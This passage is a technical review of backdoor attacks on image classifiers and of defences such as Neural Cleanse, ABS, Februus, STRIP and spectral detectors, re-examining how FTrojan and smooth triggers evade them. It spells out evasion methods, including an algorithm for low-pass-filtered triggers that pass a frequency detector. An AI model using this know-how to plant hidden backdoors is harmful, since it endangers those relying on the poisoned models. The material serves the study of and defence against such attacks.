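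The method also flagged 23 uninfected labels in the YouTube Face network and one in Trojan Square. The team argues that warnings about these labels are useful because they are easier to attack than the others. That is fair, but it means that a flagged label is weak evidence that someone planted a backdoor.

### Larger patches, and other ways to fail

Neural Cleanse tested the size assumption by stamping white squares on traffic signs, from 4 by 4 up to 16 by 16 pixels. Detection worked for squares up to 14 by 14, or 19% of the image. Beyond that, the infected label's norm was similar to those of the uninfected labels, and the index dropped below 2. The limit was 39% of the image on YouTube Face and 18% on handwritten digits. Neural Cleanse attributes the difference to the number of labels. A network with more classes needs a larger change before it puts every image into one class, so a larger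 trigger can still stand out.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, report a much lower limit for a different network (VGG19) on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse found every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. They also show that the search can find the wrong pattern. With a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target, it found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a shape that looked like a wing the other 40%, depending on the random starting point. A wing also makes a network predict "airplane", and its mask is no smaller than the masks for other labels.

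Detection also depends on the number of infected labels, because the outlier test assumes that most labels are clean. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult once an attacker had infected more than 8 of the 43 labels. The reconstructed triggers still looked right, and a person inspecting them could have spotted the problem, but the index no longer revealed it.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, found two further failures of Neural Cleanse with ordinary small patches. First, its index is useless when there are only two labels. The median of two norms lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, the MAD equals that distance, and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Second, they ran the released code on four deep networks with patches covering 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse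 classified both the clean and the backdoored version correctly in only one of the eight combinations of network and dataset, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. In the other seven it flagged both versions or neither.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, agree that the search often gets stuck, and attribute this to the universal adversarial patches that clean networks also have. But they report nearly the opposite pattern for network size. In their experiments, Neural Cleanse detected backdoors in larger models but often failed to reconstruct the exact trigger. In smaller models it often missed the backdoor, but reconstructed the trigger well when it did find one. The two studies used different networks and data, and I would not draw a rule about depth from either. Both give good reason to test the same network with a plain patch before attributing a missed frequency trigger to the frequency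 domain.

The implementation in *Poison-then-Hide* gives the L1 term a fixed weight of 0.02, runs 300 steps per label, and adds a small penalty on total variation, which measures differences between neighbouring mask values. That penalty favours solid blocks over scattered pixels, so this version is more biased towards patches than the 2019 original.

### ABS, TABOR and K-Arm

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) starts by testing individual neurons inside the network. Liu and colleagues borrowed the idea from neurology, where doctors apply a current to part of the brain and observe the effect. The defender feeds in a clean image, holds the other neurons in a layer fixed, and varies one neuron's activation. A neuron is suspect if some setting strongly raises the score of one label regardless of the image.

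A neuron that detects a distinctive real feature can behave the same way, so ABS then checks the suspect neuron by reconstructing an input trigger that excites it, applying the trigger to clean images, and measuring how often the network gives the target label. This share is the attack success rate of the reconstructed trigger, or REASR. According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code keeps the ten most suspicious neurons and flags a backdoor if the REASR exceeds 88%.

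Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks with a single clean image per label, and report detection rates above 90% in most cases. ABS doesn't need the trigger to be small or local. It can also reconstruct simple transformations of the whole image, and the tests included Instagram filters as triggers. Its main assumption is that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target label's score, and Liu and colleagues state that the method may fail if an attack needs several neurons to act together.

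TABOR, also from 2019, adds constraints on the trigger's shape or colour to the Neural Cleanse search. These are meant to rule out false triggers, but they also make the method rely more on the assumption that the trigger is a patch. K-Arm, which Guangyu Shen and colleagues published in 2021, mainly aims to reduce computation. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem in statistics, searching briefly on each label and then spending most of the remaining time on the labels that look most promising. For patch triggers it still judges a label by the size of the reconstructed trigger, so it should miss most of the backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses.

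### FTrojan against Neural Cleanse and ABS

Wang and colleagues, the FTrojan team, ran the original Neural Cleanse code on two of their backdoored networks and on clean ones.

| Dataset | Anomaly index, clean network | Anomaly index, FTrojan network |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 1.33 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.25 | 1.85 |

Both backdoored networks passed because their indices were below 2. They passed narrowly, particularly on CIFAR-10, and both had a higher index than the clean network. With one number per network, we can't tell whether a second training run would have put either of them above the threshold.

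Two other frequency attacks also got past Neural Cleanse. Hammoud and Ghanem reported an index below 2 for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. Yue and colleagues found no label with an index above 2 on a ResNet-18 trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images.

The FTrojan team could test ABS only with the program its developers had released, which runs on CIFAR-10. The REASR was 0 for both the backdoored and the clean network, whether ABS looked for a pixel trigger or a transformation, so ABS did not distinguish them. The team thinks this is probably because a trigger scattered over the image affects many neurons, while ABS looks for one or a few.

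That may be right, but an ordinary white square could well have produced the same result at the 5% poisoning rate the FTrojan team used. Qiu and colleagues tested ABS on networks with 50%, 11% and 1.5% of the training data poisoned with small patches. ABS detected the backdoor only at 50%. At the two lower rates, its scores were about the same as for a clean network, even though the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates a backdoor in a few neurons and lighter poisoning spreads it out.

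They also trained the backdoor into a clean network while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value, again with a small patch as the trigger and half of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the REASR was 0.2176, against 0.2124 for the clean network. So an attacker can spread a backdoor over many neurons without changing the trigger, and whether the assumption about neurons holds depends at least partly on how the network was trained.

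Some of the evidence on ABS is positive. In *MM-BD*, which proposes a competing detector, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) found that ABS caught 29 of 30 CIFAR-10 networks with a BadNets patch and 20 of 30 with a faint chessboard over the whole image, while wrongly flagging 2 of 30 clean ones. They adjusted the detection thresholds of rival methods to get the best out of them, which may partly explain why ABS did better here than in other tests. On these numbers, ABS is less reliable against a dispersed trigger but still useful.

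### Does a dispersed trigger defeat the mask?

The FTrojan paper gives the usual explanation for the Neural Cleanse result, which is that the method works when the trigger is fairly small and fixed, and FTrojan's trigger covers the entire image. This would be correct if Neural Cleanse counted the pixels a trigger touches, and the Neural Cleanse paper does describe trigger size that way in places. But the search minimises the L1 norm, which is the sum of the mask values. This sum equals the pixel count for a mask of zeros and ones, but it can be far smaller for a faint mask.

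We can work out roughly what FTrojan's trigger would cost. Take a pixel of medium brightness, 127 on the scale from 0 to 255, set the pattern to white there and set the mask to 0.018. The formula turns the pixel into

$$0.982\times127+0.018\times255\approx129.3$$

which is 2.3 levels brighter. That is the typical change that FTrojan's default trigger makes to a small image. Where the trigger darkens a pixel, we set the pattern to black instead. If we do this at all 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 image, the L1 norm is

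$$1{,}024\times0.018\approx18$$

The white 4-by-4 square has a norm of 16. The FTrojan variant that alters red, green and blue directly has a typical change of 1.33 levels, which gives a norm of about 11 by the same calculation. Its trigger covers the whole image, but by Neural Cleanse's measure it is about as small as the square.

The imitation is approximate, because a white pixel can't get any whiter and a black one moves by 4.6 levels instead of 2.3. But no pixel moves the wrong way, and the average change is about right. The three colours also share one mask value, which has to be large enough for the colour that changes most, usually blue. Allowing for that moves the estimate to between 17 and 21.

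If FTrojan's target label had a norm of 18 on the traffic-sign network from the sample output, its index would be (64.47 − 18)/13.24, or 3.5. The FTrojan paper reports 1.62 on its own network. Something other than the trigger's size in the mask formula must explain the difference, and there are at least three possibilities. The search may never find the faint mask, because it would have to get a thousand tiny values and their colours right together, and using a feature such as a wing or a road-sign border is easier. The network may also respond too weakly to an approximate copy of the ripples for the copy to reach the required 99%. Or the uninfected labels in that network may have had small or widely scattered norms, which would lower the index of any trigger, including a patch. The index alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because it combines the target label's norm with the other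 labels' norms.

The calculation comes out differently for large images, where the FTrojan team used a stronger trigger, with a typical change of about 3.3 levels. On a 224-by-224 image, the mask would need a norm of about 1,300, more than twice the 576 of the patch that the Neural Cleanse team stamped on face images of the same size. Dispersal would then be a reasonable explanation, unless the attacker used only 9 of the 49 blocks, which would lower the norm to about 240. But the FTrojan team's Neural Cleanse results are for small images, from traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

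Yue and colleagues' trigger has an average PSNR of about 24 decibels on CIFAR-10, which is a typical change of 16 levels and would need a mask norm of nearly 130. It also changes the pixels differently in each image, which no single mask and pattern can copy well, so Neural Cleanse had little chance against it. Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger is much fainter, at about 43 decibels on CIFAR-10, so its size would not be an obstacle. They attribute their result to the trigger being invisible and varying from image to image, and the variation is the more convincing reason.

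### What a chessboard trigger adds

The best available check on the calculation comes from MM-BD, whose comparison included a trigger that added a faint chessboard pattern to the whole image. This trigger is similar to a frequency trigger because most of a chessboard's energy is in one of FTrojan's two bands.

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes a global pattern that changes each affected pixel by about 0.0051 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a total L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) of 0.2. On 32-by-32 colour images, these figures agree if the pattern changes half of the pixels, or 512, as a chessboard does. A white pattern with a mask of about 0.01 on those pixels would imitate it on a medium-bright image. The mask's L1 norm would be roughly 5, a third of the white square's. If the MM-BD team's chessboard was about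 as faint, Neural Cleanse should find it easily.

The table below gives the share of networks for which Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor and identified the correct target label when images of many classes could carry the trigger. Each figure covers 30 networks.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 100% | 90.0% |
| One altered pixel | 36.7% | 66.7% |
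| Single-colour patch | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Blended noisy patch | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| Clean networks wrongly flagged | 43.3% | 33.3% |

The chessboard trigger, which covers the most pixels, was the easiest to catch on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the single-pixel trigger escaped nearly two thirds of the time, while the BadNets patch was caught 96.7% of the time, about as often as the chessboard. TABOR showed the same pattern despite its added constraints, catching 93.3% of the CIFAR-10 chessboards and 73.3% of the BadNets patches.

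Neural Cleanse falsely flagged 13 of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks, so a warning from it would mean little in practice. Some of these false alarms may come from the thresholds, which the MM-BD team tuned for detection accuracy and which may not match the standard value of 2. The high false-alarm rate doesn't explain the chessboard result, however, because a detection counted only if the target label was correct. Flagging one random label out of ten in 43% of networks would have identified the right label in only about 4% of them.

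Detection of the chessboard trigger on CIFAR-10 fell to 66.7% when the attacker used a single source class, so that the trigger worked only on, say, pictures of cats. Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on images of every class, and such a backdoor doesn't provide one. This limitation doesn't depend on whether the trigger is spatial.

### Which part of the assumption fails

The calculation and the chessboard results suggest that Neural Cleanse needs a trigger that some mask with a low total can imitate and that makes roughly the same change in every image. They also suggest that, at least on small images, the trigger does not have to cover few pixels or sit in one region. FTrojan appears to meet both conditions on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Attacks that overwrite coefficients, or blend them with the image's own, do not make the same change in every image, and a mask with a low total cannot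 imitate a strong trigger spread over a large image.

This makes FTrojan's low index harder to explain, and I think the search is the most likely cause. Liu and colleagues, and Lukas and Kerschbaum, both found that it can settle on something other than the trigger even when the trigger is an ordinary patch. The chessboard is an imperfect stand-in for FTrojan's trigger, though, because it changes brightness, while FTrojan's ripples are coloured and combine two frequencies. Either difference could make the trigger harder to find. The MM-BD team also used different networks from FTrojan's.

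A defender who knows the trigger could mostly settle this by starting the Neural Cleanse search on an FTrojan network from the faint mask calculated above, instead of from a random point. If the search stayed there and the norm was near 18, the trigger was within reach and the original search missed it. If the mask failed to set off the backdoor, or its norm grew to match those for the other labels, the usual explanation would be closer to the truth than the arithmetic suggests.

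## Defences that look for a suspicious region or overlay other images

Neural Cleanse and ABS examine a trained network before deployment, while SentiNet, Februus and STRIP examine each image as the running network receives it. The last three don't have to reconstruct a trigger, because a triggered image already contains it. SentiNet and Februus use Grad-CAM heat maps to look for the part of the image that holds the trigger. STRIP overlays other images on the incoming one and checks how the network's prediction reacts, without trying to locate the trigger.

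### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a way to show which parts of an image led a convolutional network to a particular class. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly some learned feature, such as fur or a wheel, appears at each position. Grad-CAM first measures how much the score for class c, written y^c, depends on each feature map A^k:

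$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here i and j are the row and column in the map, and Z is the number of positions. The heat map is the sum of the feature maps, weighted by these numbers:

$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. The map is coarse. For VGG, a common network design, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image.

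The map's cells are small enough to locate a sticker. But FTrojan's ripples repeat roughly every two and every four pixels across the whole image, so each cell contains several complete ripples and the trigger doesn't make any cell stand out from its neighbours. Selvaraju and colleagues also report that their maps are robust to adversarial images, in which someone has changed the pixels slightly to fool the network. This robustness is useful for explaining a prediction, but it suggests that a faint change across the whole image may leave little trace on the map.

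### SentiNet

*SentiNet* (2018) uses the heat map to cut out the region that mattered most. The defender pastes it onto a set of clean images and counts how many of them the network now puts in the class it predicted for the original. A trigger sticker will move most of them into that class. An ordinary region can do the same if it is big enough to hide what lies underneath, so SentiNet also fills the region with an inert pattern and records the network's confidence. If the confidence stays high, the region isn't hiding much, and its original contents must be causing the change of class.

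SentiNet needs the first two parts of the spatial-domain assumption, that the trigger covers few pixels and lies in one region. It also needs the trigger to still work when moved to another image, which is a version of the third part. The SentiNet paper explicitly limits its scope to attacks that are confined to a contiguous part of the image and reusable across images. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, report that SentiNet accepts 5.74% of triggered images and rejects 6.04% of clean ones, and that it becomes less effective as the trigger grows.

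The FTrojan paper does not test SentiNet, but its results on large images suggest how SentiNet would perform. A region cut from a triggered image carries only the ripples inside it, and a trigger in 4 of the 49 blocks of a large image mostly failed to activate the backdoor, so a small region would probably convert few images. A region large enough to carry a working trigger would cover much of the underlying image, and the inert pattern would then lower the network's confidence too, as it does for harmless large regions.

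### Februus

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses the same heat map to find the most influential region of an image, then removes and repaints that region before the network makes its final prediction. It does this to every image, since any of them might carry a trigger. This suits a self-driving car, which has to classify the sign in front of it and can't reject the image.

Februus rescales the heat map to run from 0 to 1 and replaces the hottest area with a neutral colour. A sensitivity setting controls the size of that area. Leaving the hole unfilled lowers accuracy by as much as 10%, so Februus fills it with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network paints the missing part while others learn to tell painted images from real ones. The defender can train the GAN on clean images without labels. Doan and colleagues chose the sensitivity that removed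 as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out images below 2%.

Februus needs the trigger to sit in a compact area that the heat map picks out and that is small enough to repaint. The trigger can look like anything, and its pixels can differ between images. On traffic signs, a Post-it covering a quarter of the image had an ASR of only 1.93% after Februus, but accuracy on the repainted images fell to 80.61%. Accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than about 14% of the image. Februus also handled a trigger in two separate pieces, so requiring "one region" is slightly stricter than necessary.

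Doan and colleagues also tried to beat their own defence by training a backdoored network to keep the trigger off the heat map. Strong versions of this training lowered accuracy and ASR, and the network's average confidence fell below 20%, which a defender could notice. FTrojan avoids this trade-off because its trigger already covers the whole image and the training needs no extra objective.

### FTrojan against Februus

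Wang and colleagues, who developed FTrojan, ran the released Februus code with its default settings. The table shows their results beside Doan and colleagues' results for patches, with the clean-image accuracy each team reported.

| Trigger | Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-it | GTSRB | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
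| Flower, 8 by 8 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| FTrojan | GTSRB | 88.62% | 72.82% | 97.56% | 22.15% |
| FTrojan | CIFAR-10 | 99.55% | 76.73% | 86.42% | 10.60% |

The ASR figures are as expected if cutting out a region removes only part of a trigger that covers the image. Wang and colleagues support this explanation with heat maps of photographs and faces. The maps for triggered images show no unusual hot spot and resemble those for clean images, though the warm area is generally somewhat larger. However, they drew these maps from the large images, while the Februus test used the small ones.

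They also write that Februus assumes a trigger is usually not in the centre of the image. This is a mistake, because Doan and colleagues put a sticker in the middle of Belgian traffic signs, and Februus lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.12%. Doan and colleagues do exclude triggers made of perturbation noise from their threat model, and FTrojan's trigger is close to that.

The fall in clean accuracy is harder to explain. Clean images have no trigger, so the spread of the trigger can't cause the fall. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the distortion from repainting a large area, but a defender who followed the Februus procedure would have rejected any setting that lowered accuracy by more than 2%. The default settings were probably chosen for Doan and colleagues' own networks and may not suit the FTrojan team's.

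If the accuracy figures are right, the ASR figures are hard to interpret. A network that gave every repainted CIFAR-10 image the same label would have an accuracy of 10%, and if that label were the target, its ASR would be 100% even without a trigger. The paper doesn't report how many repainted clean images received the target label, which we would need to know to separate the backdoor's effect from the damage caused by repainting.

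The FTrojan team may instead have measured accuracy on repainted *triggered* images, as the main results table in the Februus paper does, and may have used the same code. A triggered image that gets the target label can't also get its correct one, so accuracy and attack success rate would then have to add up to about 100% or less. They add up to 95.0% on traffic signs and 87.3% on CIFAR-10. If so, clean images were unaffected, and accuracy is low because the trigger still works on about three quarters of the images. The sums don't prove this, since two unrelated figures could also add up to less than 100%.

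Februus did not protect these networks, but the team does not report testing a patch trigger on its own networks with the same settings. That control would have shown how much of the failure was due to the trigger.

### STRIP

Gao and colleagues exploit a weakness of most backdoors, that the trigger works on any image. If we overlay a clean photograph of a dog with a photograph of a ship, the network's prediction becomes uncertain and depends on which ship we chose. If the dog photograph carries a trigger that survives the overlay, the network still predicts the target label with high confidence.

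For each incoming image, STRIP makes N overlays (usually 100) with randomly chosen clean images and passes them all through the network. For each overlay it calculates the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and then averages:

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}\Big)$$

Here y_{n,i} is the probability that the network gives to class i for overlay n, and M is the number of classes. The entropy is 0 if the network gives all the probability to one class, and about 3.3 if it splits it evenly between ten. STRIP flags the image if H is below a boundary. Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how widely the network spreads probability across classes for each overlay. H would also be 0 for an image whose overlays each received a different label with probability 1. For clean images, varied labels and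 spread-out probabilities usually occur together.

The defender sets the entropy boundary from clean images alone, by choosing what share of them to flag by mistake. On one CIFAR-10 network, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a normal distribution, 1% of them lie below about 0.27, and Gao and colleagues used 0.28. None of the 2,000 triggered images they tested had an entropy above 0.00000001, so STRIP caught them all. Gao and colleagues stress that the boundary is specific to each network.

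STRIP doesn't need the trigger to be small or local. Gao and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture over entire CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency, and STRIP separated triggered from clean images perfectly. It also worked on a patch at 90% transparency, accepting 0.10% of triggered images with the boundary set to reject 0.5% of clean ones. Of the five parts of the spatial-domain assumption, STRIP relies only on the fourth, that the trigger survives overlaying. However, Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is ineffective against triggers that work only on images of certain classes.

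An attacker can also target the entropy directly. Gao and colleagues added overlaid triggered images with random labels to the training data, which made the entropies of clean and triggered images similar while the ASR stayed at 99.95%. But this also raised the entropy of clean images above 3.0, an abnormal value that would reveal the tampering.

### FTrojan against STRIP

Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of STRIP and report that it accepted 98.00% of triggered traffic signs and 77.40% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, which means it flagged 2.00% and 22.60% respectively.

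| Dataset | Entropy boundary | Clean images flagged | Triggered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.133 | 4.10% | 2.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 10.95% | 22.60% |

On traffic signs, STRIP did worse than chance, flagging triggered images about half as often as clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it flagged triggered images twice as often as clean ones, which suggests that the trigger survived the overlay in some images.

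Wang and colleagues say they searched for the best boundary. The two they used also appear in Gao and colleagues' results for other networks, where 0.133 rejected 2% of clean traffic signs and 0.30 rejected 0.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. On the FTrojan networks, the same boundaries rejected far more clean images. This looks like a calibration error, but it can't explain why STRIP failed, because correcting it would mean lowering the boundary, and STRIP would then have flagged even fewer triggered images.

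A bigger problem is that the team reports no control test of the same code on a white-square trigger. We therefore can't rule out that their implementation would also have missed a patch, for example because of how strongly it weights the second image.

### What overlaying does to the trigger

Wang and colleagues explain the result by saying that overlaying images changes the frequency domain "dramatically", so that the trigger stops working. Because the DCT is linear, we can check this. Let x be the clean image, t the trigger's pixel pattern with DCT coefficients δ, and c the image laid over it. If the overlay gives them weights a and b, then

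$$D\big(a(x+t)+b\,c\big)=a\,D(x)+a\,\delta+b\,D(c)$$

Overlaying a second image leaves the trigger's coefficients in the same positions, multiplied by a. The overall frequency content changes a great deal, but mostly at low frequencies, where photographs have most of their content and FTrojan has no trigger. Overlaying could therefore disable the trigger only by weakening it, masking it with the second image's content, or clipping it.

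Blending weakens the trigger whenever a is below 1. Gao and colleagues name the software function they used for blending but not the weights, and the FTrojan paper doesn't give its weights either. If both weights are one half, FTrojan's magnitude falls from 30 to 15, and the typical pixel change on small images falls from 2.3 brightness levels to about 1.2. Rounding to whole brightness levels does little further damage to the trigger, because the rounding errors spread over all 1,024 coefficients of a block and come to about 0.3 in each, compared with the trigger's 15.

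The overlay also halves the strength of a white square. On a mid-grey background, the square stands out by 128 levels before the overlay and by 64 after it, which is still easy to see. Even the patch at 90% transparency could change a mid-grey pixel by up to 13 levels, several times FTrojan's typical change. So the overlay halves the strength of both kinds of trigger, but they differ in how much strength they can lose before the network stops responding.

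Drowning is a smaller effect than it seems. The second image adds its own content at the trigger's frequencies, but the overlay also scales down the first image's content there. If the two are independent and of similar size, the background at a given coefficient changes by a factor of √(a² + b²), so the trigger's strength relative to the background changes by

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

With equal weights this is 0.71, so a trigger of magnitude 30 would stand out from its background about as much as one of magnitude 21 in an ordinary image. The same reasoning applies to Hammoud and Ghanem's Fourier attack.

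Clipping depends on the blending weights. If they add up to 1, a blend of two valid images stays between 0 and 255, so nothing is clipped. If the code adds the images without weighting them, two mid-grey pixels already come to 254, so perhaps half the pixels are clipped to 255 and lose the trigger's ripples. A white square would survive unchanged, because white plus anything is clipped back to white. A patch would then have an advantage over a frequency trigger, though the advantage would come from how the code combines the images.

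Wang and colleagues also measured ASR at magnitudes from 1 to 50, and found that the attack succeeds once the magnitude is above "a certain threshold". That experiment appears to use a new network for each magnitude, so the ASR at 15 shows how well a network can learn a trigger of that strength. The RGB version of FTrojan showed that networks can learn triggers about that faint. STRIP's result depends instead on whether a network that learned a trigger of 30 still responds when overlaying reduces it to 15, which can't be determined from the published curve.

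Weakening is the most likely cause, though drowning may contribute. Weakening may also explain why STRIP flagged so few triggered traffic signs. If a half-strength trigger raises the target label's probability without making it the top prediction, the network spreads its probability over more classes and the entropy goes up, so the image looks less suspicious than a clean one.

A simple, direct test would be to apply the trigger at magnitude 15 to ordinary images, without any overlay, and measure the ASR on the network trained at 30. If the ASR collapsed, weakening alone would be enough to explain the result. A defender could also give the incoming image more weight. With weights of 0.8 for the incoming image and 0.2 for the overlay, the trigger keeps a magnitude of 24 and loses only 3% of its strength relative to the background. However, clean images also keep more of their own content,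 so their predictions become more confident and harder to tell from those of triggered images.

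## Detecting triggers in the spectrum, and triggers made to pass that check

STRIP and Februus work with an image's pixels, but a defender can also calculate the image's DCT and look for additions at high frequencies, where photographs have little content. Zeng and colleagues built a detector on this idea in 2021. In the same paper they designed a trigger that evades the detector, and later attackers have refined that approach.

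### Why ordinary triggers leave high-frequency traces

Zeng and colleagues added triggers to CIFAR-10 images and compared their average spectrum with that of clean images. The triggers included the BadNets white square, a Hello Kitty picture blended over the image, and faint noise. On face photographs they also tried smiles and other features drawn by a generative network. All of the triggers left strong traces at high frequencies, and the result was the same on traffic signs.

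A patch leaves traces in the spectrum because of its sharp edges. On a 32-by-32 grid, about 8% of the energy of a white 4-by-4 corner square lies in coefficients with at least one of their two frequencies in the upper half. If the square is about 116 brightness levels brighter than its background, those 768 coefficients have a typical size of 4.6. This is faint in any single coefficient, but the pattern is nearly the same in every triggered image.

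The other triggers leave traces for different reasons. Faint noise changes from one pixel to the next, so it consists largely of high frequencies. Generative networks enlarge a small grid into a full image, and this upsampling leaves regular artefacts.

The explanation for blended triggers is less convincing. Zeng and colleagues argue that combining two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels differ more. But the DCT is linear, so blending two photographs blends their spectra in the same proportions. If both have little high-frequency content, so does the blend. The high-frequency traces more likely come from the trigger picture, Hello Kitty, which is a cartoon with hard outlines. A photograph blended in faintly should be harder to detect.

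### A classifier trained on spectra

The detector is an ordinary image classifier that takes DCT coefficients as input and sorts images into clean and triggered. Zeng and colleagues did not train it on real triggers. They took clean images and altered copies of them in five generic ways:

- a white rectangle of random size in a random place
- a rectangle of random colour
- random noise
- a random shadow
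- a faint blend with another image from the dataset

For CIFAR-10 this gave 50,000 clean and 50,000 altered images. Half of the test images were clean, and the other half had triggers that were not in the training set.

| Dataset | Triggered images detected, DCT input | Triggered images detected, pixel input | Clean images wrongly flagged, DCT input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 26.3% | 2.3% |
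| GTSRB | 98.1% | 36.4% | 12.1% |
| PubFig | 99.5% | 79.1% | about 1.4% for most triggers |

The first two columns are averages over the six or seven triggers tried on each dataset, and the overall average with DCT input is 98.5%. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures, since half of the test images were clean. By the same calculation, the pixel classifier flagged about 67% of clean faces, so its 79.1% on PubFig is a weak result.

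The false alarms matter more than one would expect from the 98.5% figure. If 5% of a training set carried a trigger, about 69% of the images the detector flagged would be poisoned for CIFAR-10, but only about 30% for traffic signs. A defender can tolerate losing some clean training images, but in a deployed system where triggers are rare, most alarms would be false.

The detector also needs clean data similar to the images it will check. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on traffic signs, it still caught nearly all the triggers but flagged about 63% of clean signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones reduced this to about 17%, but also reduced detection of the blended trigger from 96.18% to 45.67%.

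Zeng and colleagues say the detector needs no knowledge of the attack, which is slightly too strong. The white rectangles in their training data closely resemble the BadNets square, and they chose the size of the network by comparing results on the test triggers. Adding a sixth convolutional layer raised accuracy on the training data only from 98.58% to 98.64%, but raised detection of the white square from 77.33% to 90.50%. A defender who had never seen these triggers would have had little reason to add that layer.

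Triggers are easier to detect in large images. For images wider than about 160 pixels, a linear classifier on the DCT coefficients was enough, but on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images a linear classifier caught only 28.41% of the white-square triggers.

### Smooth triggers

After showing that existing triggers leave high-frequency traces, Zeng and colleagues asked whether a trigger without them, which they call a smooth trigger, could still work. Triggers made by passing ordinary patches and pictures through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, worked poorly on CIFAR-10. The average ASR over five such triggers was 75.54%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.50% to 76.29%.

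They therefore treated the design as an optimisation problem with two levels. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for a trigger δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i L(x_i+\delta,\,y_t;\,\theta_p)+\lambda\,\Omega(\delta;g)$$

subject to

$$\theta_p=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_i L(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\sum_j L(x_j+\delta,\,y_t;\theta)\Big]$$

L is the classification error, y_t is the target label, g is a low-pass filter, and Ω measures the trigger's roughness using that filter. In the first line, the attacker looks for a smooth trigger δ that makes the network θ_p assign every triggered image to the target label. In the second line, the victim trains θ_p on data that include the poisoned images x_j + δ. The problem is hard to solve because each change to δ changes the trained network, so an exact solution would require retraining at every step.

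The practical algorithm avoids this by using a clean network that the attacker has already trained:

1. Start with an empty trigger and a random target label.
2. For each image that the network does not yet put in the target class, calculate the pixel change that would push it there.
3. Pass that change through the low-pass filter and add the result to the trigger.
4. After each pass through the images, apply the trigger to a sample and count how many the network gets wrong. Make the most common wrong label the new target.
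5. Stop when the error rate reaches a chosen level.

Filtering each update works better than penalising roughness, because the raw updates contain sharp local spikes. The algorithm also rescales the triggered image to the valid pixel range instead of clipping it, which preserves the trigger's shape.

The algorithm leaves out the second line of the optimisation problem, since the network doesn't change during the search. It finds a smooth universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that already misleads a clean network on many images. Poisoning then strengthens this existing weakness. This would explain why the ASR reached about 95% within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network's accuracy on that data was still below 30%. Measuring how much the poisoning adds would require the ASR of the same trigger on an unpoisoned network.

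With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the final ASR was 97.25% and clean accuracy was 84.54%, about one percentage point below the unattacked network. On traffic signs the ASR was 97.86%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The original detector caught only 55.31% of the triggered signs, though it flagged far fewer than half of the clean ones.

### Retraining the detector, and Meta Neural Analysis

The detector can also learn to recognise smooth triggers. Zeng and colleagues first trained it further on images with one low-pass-filtered pattern. It recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but missed other filtered triggers and the optimised smooth trigger. Training it on the optimised trigger worked better. After one epoch on 20,000 images, half of them clean, its accuracy on that trigger was 82.49%, and it detected 89.37% of images with filtered triggers it had not seen. Rejecting the flagged images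 lowered the attack's ASR to 19.72%.

Their explanation is that the optimised trigger is the hardest to detect. In the detector's last layer, images with this smooth trigger lie closer to clean images than those with any other filtered trigger, so a boundary that separates them from clean images also separates the cruder triggers. This supports generalisation from a strong smooth trigger to weaker ones. It doesn't show whether the detector would catch a second optimised trigger, which an attacker could make by running the search again with a different filter.

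Meta Neural Analysis (MNA), which inspects models instead of images, also did poorly against smooth triggers. MNA trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored networks, then uses it to judge a new one. Zeng and colleagues measured its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Against the smooth trigger, the AUC was 0.0776, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

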